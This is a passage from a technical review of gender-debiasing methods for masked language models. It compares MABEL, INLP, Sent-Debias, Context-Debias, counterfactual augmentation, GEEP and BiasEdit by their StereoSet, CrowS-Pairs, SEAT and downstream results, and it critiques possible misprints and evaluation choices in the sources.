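| BERT-base | 84.17 → 84.54 | 60.28 → 56.25 | 66.86 → 73.98 | 57.25 → 50.76 |
| BERT-large | 86.54 → 84.93 | 63.24 → 56.76 | 63.62 → 73.45 | 55.73 → 51.15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.93 → 87.44 | 66.32 → 60.14 | 59.90 → 69.68 | 60.15 → 49.04 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.81 → 89.72 | 66.82 → 61.28 | 58.92 → 69.49 | 60.15 → 54.41 |

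The stereotype score fell by four to six and a half points for every encoder, which would be unlikely if MABEL had no effect. The LM score fell by about a point and a half for two of the encoders and rose slightly for the others. RoBERTa-base started with a higher stereotype score than BERT-base, and training brought it down to about where BERT-base had started.

One reason for caution is that He and colleagues chose MABEL's settings by their StereoSet scores. They compared three learning rates, three batch sizes and three values of α, and the results for the winning combination match those of the released model to two decimal places, so they seem to have tuned and tested on the same items. The settings mattered, since the lowest learning rate gave a stereotype score of 59.71, hardly better than BERT's, and an ICAT of 68.60. Picking the best of seven settings probably inflated ICAT by a point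 or so, which is too little to explain a gain of six points. The average over three runs is less affected than the single released model.

### The training pairs matter too

Adding an MLM loss does not guarantee good word prediction. When He et al. trained MABEL on other kinds of sentence pairs, its LM score ranged from 76.9 to 85.8.

| Training pairs | Number | LM score | Stereotype score | ICAT |
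|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI entailment (standard) | 134,200 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| MNLI entailment | 21,500 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 76.1 |
| SNLI entailment | 112,700 | 84.1 | 58.9 | 69.1 |
| SNLI neutral | 126,600 | 82.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| SNLI contradiction | 127,200 | 76.9 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased questions | 23,900 | 76.9 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| Machine-translated paraphrases | 1.3 million | 79.3 | 57.8 | 67.0 |
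| Single sentences, each encoded twice | not given | 78.4 | 57.3 | 67.0 |

The three SNLI rows are the most informative because they have similar numbers of pairs and similar text, so the masked-word training was much the same in each. In a neutral pair, the hypothesis may or may not be true, and in a contradiction it must be false. The LM score was still seven points lower with contradictions than with entailments.

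The contrastive loss probably explains this. It pulls the two sentences of a pair together, whatever their relation. If "A woman repairs a bicycle" and "A woman is asleep" form a pair, the encoder can reduce this loss by discarding the difference between repairing and sleeping. The head needs that kind of difference to predict a masked word. Entailment pairs require the encoder to discard much less.

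MNLI alone gave the best LM and stereotype scores with only a sixth of the usual data. He et al. suggest that its varied vocabulary helped. Training was also shorter, about 340 steps instead of 2,100 if the other settings stayed the same, so the debiasing losses had less time to disturb the encoder. But training on the paraphrased questions took almost as few steps and produced one of the two lowest LM scores, so short training cannot be the whole explanation. Training only on questions may prepare the encoder poorly for StereoSet, which consists mostly of statements.

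On CrowS-Pairs, the standard mixture did better than MNLI alone, with 50.8 against 53.8. The difference amounts to about eight of the 262 pairs.

The weight of the alignment loss also affects word prediction. When He and colleagues raised α from 0.01 to 0.1, the LM score fell by two points.

| α | LM score | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no alignment loss) | 85.0 | 57.3 |
| 0.01 | 85.29 | 59.67 |
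| 0.05 (standard) | 84.54 | 56.25 |
| 0.1 | 83.34 | 56.94, perhaps a misprint for 56.49 |

The paper gives a stereotype score of 56.73 for the standard setting, but the code repository gives 56.25, and only the repository's value matches the ICAT score of 73.98. The stereotype score for α = 0.1 doesn't match its ICAT score either, but swapping the last two digits of the stereotype score would correct it.

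He and colleagues conclude that a larger α makes the model fairer. The stereotype scores support this only between 0.01 and 0.05. Above 0.05 they stop improving, and the score is better with no alignment loss than with a little. Adding a very small amount of debiasing loss should not increase bias by more than two points, so chance differences between runs probably account for part of the pattern. The fall in the LM score is more convincing, because that score varies less from run to run.

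He and colleagues kept the weight of the MLM loss, λ, at 0.1, the default in SimCSE's code, in all the experiments that used that loss. It is therefore unknown whether a larger λ would have made up the points lost with contradictions or with a high α, or whether a smaller one would have been enough for the standard pairs.

### The cost to sentence vectors

Training an encoder to predict words can make its sentence vectors less useful for other tasks. He et al. found signs of this on Bias-NLI, a set of sentence pairs made from templates, such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel". In each pair, neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so the right label is always "neutral". A model that associates nurses with women may wrongly answer that one sentence implies the other.

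They froze each encoder, trained a linear probe on SNLI to choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction, and then applied the probe to Bias-NLI. They did the same with the version of SimCSE that trains on entailment pairs, which resembles MABEL without the gender swaps or the alignment loss. A perfect model would score 1 on each of the three measures.

| Frozen encoder | Average probability of "neutral" | Share labelled neutral | Share with probability above 0.5 |
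|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.239 |
| SimCSE | 0.502 | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| SimCSE with MLM loss | 0.412 | 0.551 | 0.264 |
| MABEL without MLM loss | 0.571 | 0.853 | 0.710 |
| MABEL | 0.538 | 0.837 | 0.653 |

Adding the MLM loss removed almost all of SimCSE's gain over BERT, while MABEL lost much less. He et al. conclude that masked language modelling harms the sentence-level knowledge in the vectors. The SimCSE result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the MLM loss keeps the whole encoder close to its original state, so the contrastive loss can change it less. This would keep the MLM head working but limit the improvement in the sentence vectors.

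The two versions of MABEL in the table above may differ in training data as well as in loss. The figures for MABEL without the MLM loss appear again in a test of different alignment losses, where, according to the caption, all the models were trained on SNLI only. The SimCSE comparison doesn't have this problem, and it shows the larger drop.

According to He and colleagues, the effect is reversed after the encoders themselves are fine-tuned, and the MLM loss improves all three measures, but their table of results contradicts this.

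| Fine-tuned encoder | Average probability of "neutral" | Share labelled neutral | Share with probability above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MABEL | 0.917 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| MABEL without MLM loss | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.976 |

MABEL is ahead on two measures by less than 0.01, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. It is behind on the first measure by 0.053, more than twice that measure's standard deviation of 0.02. The MLM loss therefore made no clear difference to how often the model was right after fine-tuning, and it may have made the model less confident.

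Results on other tasks are mixed. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) tested adding an MLM loss to SimCSE. It slightly improved the average on classification tasks like those in SentEval, but lowered scores on tests of whether similar sentences have similar vectors. Removing the MLM loss from MABEL slightly raised the SentEval average and slightly lowered the accuracy of the linear probe on biographies. Someone who needs only sentence vectors might do slightly better without the MLM loss, but the differences are small except on Bias-NLI.

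### Can word prediction bring the stereotypes back?

BERT learned its stereotypes by predicting masked words, so further training on that task could teach them again. If "she" follows "the nurse said" nine times out of ten in the training text, a model minimises its loss by giving "she" a probability of 90%. An MLM loss on such text would work directly against the debiasing losses.

Gender-swapped text removes this incentive. Let n(w, c) be the number of times word w fills a blank in context c, and let c′ be the same context with the genders swapped. If w has no gender of its own, adding a swapped copy of every sentence gives the new count

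N(w, c) = n(w, c) + n(w, c′)

The formula gives the same count for c′, so every such word becomes equally common in the male and female versions of a context, and the best prediction is the same for both. By the same reasoning, "he" and "she" become equally common in a context without other gendered words. This fits the result of Hossain and colleagues, who trained BERT on swapped text and brought its preference between the two pronouns close to zero.

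A model that treats girls and boys equally can still have a stereotype score other than 50. Suppose that in sentences about girls, "soft" fills a blank 30 times and "determined" 10 times, while the counts for boys are 20 and 10. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence brings the counts to 50 and 20 for both groups. A model that learned these counts perfectly would choose "soft" for both, because it is the more common word, and StereoSet would still count the choice for girls as a stereotype. Some of MABEL's remaining distance from 50 may therefore reflect word frequency, as Pikuliak and colleagues found for RoBERTa. Comparing MABEL's scores on original and swapped items would show how much.

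Frequency may also explain why swapped text on its own had little effect in the survey by Meade and colleagues. They continued BERT's masked-word training on gender-swapped Wikipedia, and He and colleagues reprint the results. The stereotype score was 59.61, only 0.7 points below BERT's, and the LM score was 83.08. Meade and colleagues also trained BERT further on unswapped Wikipedia with a higher dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network's connections. That model's stereotype score was 60.66, slightly worse than BERT's, but the difference could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that ordinary text is harmless, because BERT had already learned from Wikipedia and had few stereotypes left to pick up there, while a debiased model would have more to relearn.

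Swapping also misses any gendered word that is not on the list. MABEL's ten pairs do not include "lady" or "actress", so the text around those words keeps any associations it had. In a sentence about a waitress who forgot her keys, swapping would change "her" to "his" but leave "waitress" as it is.

It is unclear how much of MABEL's lower stereotype score comes from the MLM loss itself. The score was 57.2 without the contrastive loss and 57.3 without the alignment loss, compared with 56.2 for the full method and 60.3 for BERT. About three quarters of the improvement therefore remained after removing either debiasing loss. Each debiasing loss might be able to replace the other, or masked-word training on the swapped sentences might produce most of the improvement. He and colleagues do not report a model trained with the MLM loss alone, which would distinguish these explanations. They also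 do not report a model trained with all three losses in which only the MLM sentences are left unswapped, which would test directly whether word prediction reintroduces the stereotypes.

The risk is greater after MABEL's own training has ended. If someone continues masked-word training on unswapped legal or medical documents, the alignment loss no longer keeps the representations of the two genders close, and the model may relearn the old associations. Swapping the gendered words in those documents first would be an easy precaution.

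## Other ways to keep word prediction working

MABEL preserves word prediction by training the encoder and the prediction head on masked words throughout. Most alternatives are instead designed to keep the hidden states close enough to the original ones that the old head can still use them.

Self-Debias avoids the problem by changing only the final probabilities, not the encoder or head. The model fills the blank twice, once normally and once after a prompt that describes the text as one that "discriminates against people because of their gender". Self-Debias then lowers the probability of words that the prompt made more likely. When Meade and colleagues tried this on BERT, the LM score fell only slightly, from 84.17 to 84.09, and the stereotype score fell from 60.28 to 59.34. Pseudo-perplexity rose from 4.47 to 5.49, which means that many correct words became less probable, though seldom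 less probable than nonsense. The method does not change the vectors, so it cannot help anyone who uses BERT for classification or search.

### Removing a few directions

A projection removes chosen directions from the hidden state h. If the directions are u₁ to u_K, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new vector is

v = h − Σ (u_k · h) u_k

Suppose, as in the three-number example, that the head scores a word by the dot product of its embedding with the hidden state. The projection then changes the score of word w by

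s_new(w) − s_old(w) = − Σ (u_k · h) (e(w) · u_k)

A word whose embedding has no component along the removed directions keeps exactly the same score. This is only approximately true of BERT, whose prediction head applies a dense layer and a normalisation step before the dot product. It still explains how a projection can bring the scores of "he" and "she" together without making "fish" more likely.

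Sent-Debias, which Meade and colleagues call SentenceDebias, gets its directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In their version, the vectors came from Wikipedia sentences with gendered words and from gender-swapped copies of those sentences. The head worked as well as before, with an LM score of 84.20.

The effect on bias depended on the test. The stereotype score on StereoSet fell by less than a point, to 59.37, while the score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 57.25 to 52.29, a difference of 13 of the 262 pairs. The position of the blank may explain the difference. In the version of CrowS-Pairs that Meade and colleagues used, the model fills in the gendered word itself, so its choice depends directly on the gender direction. In StereoSet's "Girls tend to be more [MASK] than boys", the encoder's layers use the visible gendered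 words to prepare a prediction such as "soft", and removing gender from the last hidden state afterwards does not undo their influence.

INLP, the iterative projection method used in amnesic probing, removes much more. Meade and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a Wikipedia sentence contained a male word, a female word or neither, and ran 80 rounds for BERT. Each three-class classifier uses at most three directions, so INLP may have removed up to 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT's LM score fell to 80.63 and its pseudo-perplexity rose to 6.15, so the typical probability of a correct word dropped from about 22% to 16%. The stereotype score fell to 57.25 and the CrowS-Pairs score to 51.15.

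Some of this damage was probably unnecessary. LEACE would need to remove at most two directions for these three classes. Removing fewer directions might keep more of BERT's word prediction, but it might also reduce the stereotype score less, since part of INLP's effect could come from the other directions it removes.

INLP worked better on RoBERTa. The stereotype score fell from 66.32 to 60.82, while the LM score fell only from 88.93 to 88.23. MABEL's RoBERTa-base has a similar stereotype score of 60.14, but MABEL required retraining the whole encoder.

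Projection can still harm word prediction. When Meade and colleagues applied Sent-Debias to GPT-2, its perplexity rose from 30.2 to 65.5 and its LM score fell from 91.0 to 87.4. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation, whatever causes it, so the directions it found in GPT-2 may have contained much more than gender. Projection removes everything along those directions, including information the head may need to predict words.

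### Penalising change

Retraining an encoder can change every number in its hidden states. One way to limit this is to penalize moving away from the original model. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) uses such a penalty in a method now usually called Context-Debias. The method uses a list of gendered words, such as "she" and "man", and a list of target words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The training text was about 88,000 news sentences containing a word from one of the lists.

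Let E(t, x) be the vector of target word t in sentence x, and v(a) the average vector of gendered word a over all the sentences that contain it. The debiasing loss is

L_bias = Σ ( v(a) · E(t, x) )²

summed over all target words, their sentences and all gendered words. It is zero when every target word is at right angles to every gendered word. The penalty is

L_reg = Σ ‖ E_new(w, x) − E_old(w, x) ‖²

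summed over every token w in the sentences that contain a gendered word. The best version applied both losses in all layers, and the total was 0.2 L_bias + 0.8 L_reg.

The debiasing loss is stricter than a projection that removes the difference between "he" and "she". It pushes the vector for "nurse" to be at right angles to each of the vectors for "man" and "woman", so it may also remove what "nurse" shares with both, such as being a person. The penalty does not prevent this because it applies only to sentences with a gendered word, so nothing keeps the vectors of a sentence like "The nurse checked the chart" from changing.

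Kaneko and Bollegala did not test masked-word prediction. He et al. (2022) tested it on the BERT-base model that Kaneko and Bollegala had released and found an LM score of 85.42, which looks slightly better than BERT's 84.17. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger BERT with the same method and reported in *The Elephant in the Room* that it seriously damages the LM score. They gave separate results for the gender items and for the whole of StereoSet.

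| BERT-large | LM score, gender items | LM score, all items | Stereotype score, gender items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.54 | 84.40 | 63.24 |
| Context-Debias | 84.89 | 70.56 | 59.41 |
| Context-Debias with the added limit | 84.45 | 79.30 | 59.95 |

The results conflict much less when compared on the same items. He and colleagues describe their test as using only gender items, and Guo and colleagues found a loss of less than two points on those. Most of the loss was on the other items. Gender items make up about 12% of StereoSet, so the LM score on the rest must have fallen from about 84 to 69.

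This fits the gap in the penalty, because gender items usually contain words the penalty covers, such as "mother" or "girls", while items about race, religion and professions often do not. Guo and colleagues' list of neutral words also goes well beyond jobs and includes common words such as "family", "home", "strong" and "blue", so moving their vectors can affect sentences unrelated to gender. The two studies also used BERTs of different sizes and trained them separately, so testing the released BERT-base model on all items would be a useful check.

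The damage did not show in the loss. Guo and colleagues trained for 50 passes and tested the model after each one. As the loss on held-out sentences improved, the LM score on all items kept falling, reaching 66.66 by the last pass.

Their remedy is a second distance, calculated like L_reg but over the sentences that contain neutral words. They keep this distance below a fixed limit ε while minimising the original loss. This recovered nearly nine of the fourteen points lost, and the gender stereotype score rose by only half a point. Neither distance includes sentences with a masked word, although the prediction head reads the hidden state at the mask. Adding masked sentences to the penalty might recover more points.

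The study by Guo and colleagues also casts doubt on MABEL's apparent improvement in word prediction. The MABEL paper by He and colleagues gives ordinary BERT-large an LM score of 86.54, the same as its score on the gender items. Its score of 84.17 for BERT-base, however, matches the figure that Meade and colleagues calculated from all items. The gain from 84.17 to MABEL's 84.80 may therefore come from comparing different items. The comparison for BERT-large is fairer, and there MABEL lowered the score from 86.54 to 84.93. MABEL's score on the rest of StereoSet is unknown, and Context-Debias shows that a model can score well on gender items despite a large loss on the others.

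### Training on gender-swapped text

Counterfactual augmentation swaps gendered words in the training text and then uses ordinary masked-word training, so it needs no special loss. Meade and colleagues, who call this method CDA, used a tenth of English Wikipedia and trained for 2,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or about a million sequences in total. They also trained models with extra dropout for equally long on unswapped text. The extra dropout may prevent a network from relying on associations between particular words. They repeated both experiments with three random seeds.

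| Encoder | LM score before | After CDA | After extra dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.17 | 83.21 ± 0.11 | 83.14 ± 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 88.93 | 88.83 ± 0.16 | 88.84 ± 0.17 |
| ALBERT | 89.77 | 78.30 ± 1.20 | 77.51 ± 0.58 |

BERT lost about a point and RoBERTa lost almost nothing. ALBERT lost more than eleven points, even though it was being trained to predict masked words the whole time. In the main experiment, the scores were 77.11 with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and 77.05 with dropout.

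ALBERT's stereotype score also improved, from 59.93 to an average of 56.86 with CDA and 57.35 with dropout, but its loss of ability can account for all of the improvement. If ALBERT guessed on 29% of the items and answered the rest as before, its LM score would be 78.3 and its stereotype score 57.1, almost exactly the results with CDA. The same calculation for dropout gives a stereotype score of 56.9. This check is rough because the LM scores cover all items and the stereotype scores only the gender items, but it gives no evidence that swapping the words reduced the bias.

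The swapping does not explain the damage either, because the dropout model was trained on unswapped text. ALBERT also fell to 79.09 after training on text with racial terms swapped and to 75.85 with religious terms swapped. The extra dropout cannot be the main cause, since the CDA models did not use it. The remaining possible cause is the additional training on Wikipedia.

Meade and colleagues do not explain why ALBERT deteriorated so much more than the other models. One possible reason is that ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so every update changes the whole network. A learning rate that suits BERT could be too high for it. Kaneko and Bollegala also found that ALBERT's average score on five small language-understanding tasks fell from 79.2 to 67.5 after Context-Debias, and to 66.7 when they chose the words to debias at random. RoBERTa had similar losses in that experiment,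 so its stability under CDA may depend on the training method and settings.

The ALBERT result shows the limits of masked-word training as a safeguard. The MLM loss should prevent the kind of mismatch that ruined FairFil's predictions, but the encoder or the head can still get worse. The loss also depends only on the training text, while the LM score comes from short sentences written by crowdworkers.

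Pseudo-perplexity could show what went wrong with ALBERT, but Meade and colleagues published it only for BERT and GPT-2. If ALBERT improved on Wikipedia while getting worse on StereoSet, it specialised too much in encyclopedia articles. If it got worse on both, the training was probably too aggressive, and a lower learning rate might have prevented the decline.

The two debiased ALBERT models also show that a single score can miss large differences. Their LM scores are nearly the same, but on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, the CDA model scored 53.1 after fine-tuning and the dropout model 12.4. ALBERT had scored 55.5 before debiasing.

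The choice of text can also matter. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue that mechanically swapped sentences differ too much from the text a model was first trained on. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words and then uses a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite each sentence with more context. It also discards the 30% of rewritten sentences that are most ambiguous to the smaller model. To measure ambiguity, it samples several rewordings, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates how widely the probability is spread across the meanings.

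In the Context-CDA tests, ordinary CDA lowered BERT's LM score from 79.87 to 68.41, while Context-CDA lowered it only to 78.67. Context-CDA also had a slightly better stereotype score, at 57.75 compared with 58.55 for CDA and 59.95 for the original model. The rewriting therefore seems to prevent most of the loss in LM score, at least in this set-up.

Ordinary CDA lowered BERT's word-prediction score by eleven points here, but by only one in the survey by Meade and colleagues. Repeated training on the same text is a likely reason for the difference. Parihar and colleagues trained on a collection of news commentary, and their bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes. Meade and colleagues used about a million sequences from Wikipedia, which was already part of BERT's training data. A larger corpus and fewer passes might therefore protect word prediction as well as rewriting does.

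Parihar and colleagues' figures for other methods are less reliable. They report LM scores of 51.65 for MABEL and 50.25 for INLP, close to what random guessing would give, although other researchers measured scores above 80 for both. They may have tested these models with a prediction head that did not fit. They also appear to have swapped the LM scores of Self-Debias and Sent-Debias.

Masked-word training can also come after debiasing instead of during it, to refit a prediction head that no longer matches the encoder. Freezing the encoder during this training would stop it from relearning the stereotypes, although the head could still learn to use any stereotypes left in the vectors.

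### Freezing most of the weights

In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) found that training all of RoBERTa's weights further made it worse at other tasks. They then developed GEEP ("gender equality prompt"), which trains only new input embeddings for 303 professions. The embeddings start with random values, and GEEP trains them with the ordinary MLM loss on 6.1 gigabytes of Wikipedia sentences about professions, together with gender-swapped copies. With 768 numbers per profession, that makes about 233,000 weights, or 0.2% of the model.

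Resetting the embedding of "nurse" to random values erases its association with women, but also its association with hospitals. The model then has to relearn the word's meaning from the balanced text.

Fatemi and colleagues do not report an LM score for GEEP, but its design means it can damage word prediction only in sentences that mention one of the 303 professions or when the model predicts the professions themselves. A sentence with none of these words has the same input vectors as before, and the weights of every layer are also unchanged. Its hidden states are therefore identical, and the head gives every other word in the vocabulary the same score as before.

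The debiasing is limited for the same reason. In a sentence such as "Girls tend to be more [MASK] than boys", GEEP leaves the model's preference for "soft" over "determined" unchanged. Many of StereoSet's gender items are about words such as "mother" and "grandfather", so GEEP would probably do little to improve the stereotype score.

GEEP does reduce gender bias in predicting pronouns for professions. Fatemi and colleagues masked the pronoun in sentences such as "[MASK] is a registered nurse" and averaged the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" over all 303 professions. The average difference was 0.44 for BERT, 0.16 after training all the weights on the balanced text, and 0.13 with GEEP.

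GEEP also did less harm to RoBERTa's performance on other tasks than training all the weights did. The GLUE average was 86.5 for the original model, 83.3 with GEEP and 80.2 after training all the weights. On CoLA, the score fell from 64.1 to 50.5 with GEEP. The size of this drop is surprising because GEEP froze all the old weights, and most sentences contain none of the 303 professions, so fine-tuning on them starts from the same vectors as with ordinary RoBERTa. Fatemi and colleagues blame the new embeddings, but unstable fine-tuning may have contributed, since CoLA is a small task.

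### Editing weights with a retention loss

*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small additional networks to edit a few of a language model's weights. For each batch of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, these editor networks receive the gradient of a debiasing loss and output a change to one weight matrix in each of a few chosen layers. The rest of the model stays frozen.

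The editor networks learn from two losses. In the formulas, KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same:

L_debias = KL( P_new(stereotype) ‖ P_new(anti-stereotype) ) + KL( P_new(anti-stereotype) ‖ P_new(stereotype) )

L_retain = KL( P_old(nonsense) ‖ P_new(nonsense) )

The first makes the model treat "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" the same as the sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". The second leaves the model's treatment of the sentence unchanged when "fish" replaces "soft".

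The retention loss applies only to the nonsense sentence, so it protects only part of the model's word prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "soft" a probability of 0.02, "determined" 0.004 and "fish" 0.001. If editing lowered both "soft" and "determined" to 0.0008 and left "fish" at 0.001, it would meet both goals perfectly, because the two meaningful words would be equally likely and the nonsense word's probability would not have changed. Yet the model would now rate "fish" as more likely than either meaningful word. A better retention loss would also preserve the gap between the nonsense word and the meaningful ones, or the model's predictions on ordinary text.

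Xu and colleagues tested BiasEdit on four text generators, which predict the next word and have no masked-word head. Gender stereotype scores fell to near or below 50, but LM scores also fell, by between 4.8 points (Gemma 2B) and 13.4 points (Llama 3 8B).

Lost ability explains only part of Llama's improvement. Its stereotype score fell from 72.25 to 49.18, whereas guessing on enough items to produce its LM score would have lowered it only to about 66. However, the editor networks trained on StereoSet itself. Xu and colleagues used different terms in the training and test items, but the networks could still learn to equalise answers in that format, an advantage the other methods did not have.

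### Comparing the methods

The next table gives LM and stereotype scores before and after debiasing. The stereotype scores are for gender items.

| Method | Model | LM score | Stereotype score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debias | BERT-base | 84.2 → 84.1 | 60.3 → 59.3 | Meade and colleagues |
| Sent-Debias | BERT-base | 84.2 → 84.2 | 60.3 → 59.4 | Meade and colleagues |
| INLP | BERT-base | 84.2 → 80.6 | 60.3 → 57.3 | Meade and colleagues |
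| INLP | RoBERTa-base | 88.9 → 88.2 | 66.3 → 60.8 | Meade and colleagues |
| CDA | BERT-base | 84.2 → 83.1 | 60.3 → 59.6 | Meade and colleagues |
| CDA | ALBERT | 89.8 → 77.1 | 59.9 → 55.9 | Meade and colleagues |
| Extra dropout | ALBERT | 89.8 → 77.1 | 59.9 → 58.4 | Meade and colleagues |
| Context-Debias | BERT-base | 84.2 → 85.4 (items may differ) | 60.3 → 59.4 | He and colleagues |
| Context-Debias | BERT-large | 84.4 → 70.6 | 63.2 → 59.4 | Guo and colleagues |
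| Context-Debias with limit | BERT-large | 84.4 → 79.3 | 63.2 → 60.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| CDA | BERT | 79.9 → 68.4 | 60.0 → 58.6 | Parihar and colleagues |
| Context-CDA | BERT | 79.9 → 78.7 | 60.0 → 57.8 | Parihar and colleagues |
| BiasEdit | Gemma 2B | 94.6 → 89.8 (gender items) | 69.3 → 48.6 | Xu and colleagues |
| BiasEdit | Llama 3 8B | 95.8 → 82.4 (gender items) | 72.3 → 49.2 | Xu and colleagues |
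| GEEP | RoBERTa-base | not reported | not reported | Fatemi and colleagues |

Comparisons are safest between rows from the same source. Ordinary BERT scored 84.2 under one testing procedure and 79.9 under another, a larger difference than most of these methods make to the LM score. The LM scores from Meade and colleagues, and those from Guo and colleagues in this table, cover all of StereoSet. Parihar and colleagues used only its gender items, as did Xu and colleagues for the BiasEdit rows. A method that lowers the LM score mostly outside the gender items, as Context-Debias did, would look much better in those tests.

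Among the encoders, the methods that preserved word prediction best usually reduced the stereotype score by only a point or so. The clearest exception is INLP on RoBERTa, which lowered the stereotype score by 5.5 points and the LM score by 0.7. On BERT, INLP lowered the stereotype score by only three points and the LM score by more than three. A developer who needs the prediction head therefore cannot rely on a method's results from another encoder, and should measure the LM score on all items before and after debiasing.

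## Does the reduction in bias hold up?

A debiasing method can succeed in three ways. The encoder may predict stereotypical words less often when it fills in blanks, its vectors may carry less information about gender, and a system built on it, such as one that sorts job applications, may treat men and women more equally. MLM probing can show only the first, and only if the prediction head still works. MABEL meets that condition, since its stereotype score fell while its head could still predict words, but FairFil does not, since its head's predictions were close to chance.

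The other two claims do not follow from the first. The difference between the head's scores for two words depends on a single direction in the vector it computes, so gender information can remain in other directions. A system built on the encoder also learns from its own labelled examples, and if most of the nurses in them are women, it may learn the stereotype from them. Conversely, gender information in the vectors does no harm if the system doesn't use it.

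### MABEL and FairFil on practical tasks

He and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders for three tasks and averaged the results of three runs.

| Measure | Ideal | BERT | FairFil | MABEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-NLI: share labelled neutral | 1 | 0.879 | 0.883 | 0.977 |
| Bias-NLI: share with a probability of "neutral" above 0.7 | 1 | 0.798 | 0.845 | 0.935 |
| WinoBias: gap on harder sentences | 0 | 32.79 | 32.43 | 23.73 |
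| WinoBias: gap on easier sentences | 0 | 12.48 | 14.03 | 3.41 |
| Bias-in-Bios: overall gap, in points | 0 | 1.189 | 0.746 | 0.599 |
| Bias-in-Bios: typical gap within an occupation, in points | 0 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 13.2 |

Bias-NLI tests encoders trained for inference on SNLI with template pairs such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel", for which the right answer is always "neutral". A model that answered "neutral" to everything would get a perfect score. MABEL does not seem to do this, since its accuracy on ordinary inference questions from MNLI was 84.5%, against 84.3% for BERT.

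A more serious concern is that SNLI also supplied most of MABEL's training text. To check this, He and colleagues tested SimCSE, which trains on entailment pairs without gender swaps. SimCSE labelled 0.951 of the pairs neutral, so roughly two thirds of MABEL's gain over BERT on this measure may come from training on inference data. On the stricter measure, SimCSE scored 0.839 and MABEL 0.968, and such training accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. The debiasing therefore seems to have increased the model's confidence in correct answers more than its accuracy.

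WinoBias tests coreference. Each sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the system must work out whom the pronoun refers to. If a developer argues with a designer because "he did not like the design", "he" is the developer, which fits the stereotype. If they argue because "his design cannot be implemented", "his" refers to the designer, which goes against it. Sentences like these require knowledge of the world, while the easier ones can be resolved from grammar alone. The gap is the difference in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100, between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that don't.

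MABEL narrowed the gap mainly by doing better on the sentences that go against the stereotype, where the score rose from 54.0 to 61.2 for the harder kind and from 82.2 to 92.8 for the easier kind. These gains mean that the gap did not shrink merely because the system got worse. They are also several times larger than the variation between runs, so this is the best evidence that MABEL's debiasing carries over to a practical task. However, the gap on the harder sentences is still large, at nearly 24 points. FairFil did not narrow the gap on the harder sentences, and on the easier ones it did worse than BERT whether or not the sentence fitted the stereotype.

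The results for Bias-in-Bios, where the system guesses occupations from biographies, look better than they are. MABEL halved the overall gap, which is the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. But errors in different occupations can cancel out. A system that often failed to recognise male nurses and equally often failed to recognise female surgeons could have an overall gap of zero. To avoid this, the last row of the table gives the square root of the average squared gap across the 28 occupations. MABEL lowered this figure by only 1.2 points, about as much as BERT's result varied between runs. FairFil hardly changed it and was a point less accurate than BERT.

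MABEL's advantage was larger with frozen encoders and a linear probe. The typical gap within an occupation was 20.0 points for BERT, 15.9 for MABEL and 22.5 for FairFil. If FairFil's filter had removed the stereotypes and only scrambled everything else, a newly trained classifier should have shown a smaller gap than BERT's.

General-purpose debiasing may not be the best choice for someone who already knows the task. He et al. cite a typical gap of 11.5 points and an accuracy of 85.0% for R-LACE, a projection method that uses gender labels from the task itself.

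### MABEL's worse result on SEAT

SEAT, which compares the angles between sentence vectors, gives the opposite ranking. MABEL's average bias was 0.499, compared with 0.354 for BERT, and it scored worse than BERT on five of the six gender tests. FairFil's average was 0.188 in the same team's version.

He and colleagues put this result in an appendix because they consider SEAT unstable and a poor guide to bias in practical tasks. SEAT's inventors had also reported counter-intuitive results. These criticisms are older than MABEL, although He and colleagues have an interest in accepting them because SEAT is the one test on which their method does badly. The figures also support the criticism that SEAT is unstable. Over three runs of MABEL, the standard deviation was between 0.20 and 0.49 on individual tests and 0.09 for the average, so the increase of 0.145 in the average is suggestive but far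 from certain.

The increase may also have a technical cause. Before calculating the angles, the researchers passed the [CLS] vector through one more layer with a tanh function. If that layer still had BERT's original weights, it may no longer have matched the encoder after MABEL's training, as can happen with a prediction head. Comparing the [CLS] vectors directly would show whether the layer matters.

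Even so, the SEAT result is a reason not to say that MABEL's vectors contain less gender bias in general. The contrastive loss rewards an encoder for representing whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and SEAT may be measuring some of that information.

### Hidden bias

A method can also do well on a bias measure while leaving the bias in the vectors. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is common. Suppose one number in a vector is 1 for "nurse" and −1 for "mechanic", and debiasing shrinks these values to 0.1 and −0.1. Many measures would show an improvement. But a classifier trained on the new vectors can give that number ten times the weight and recover the association completely.

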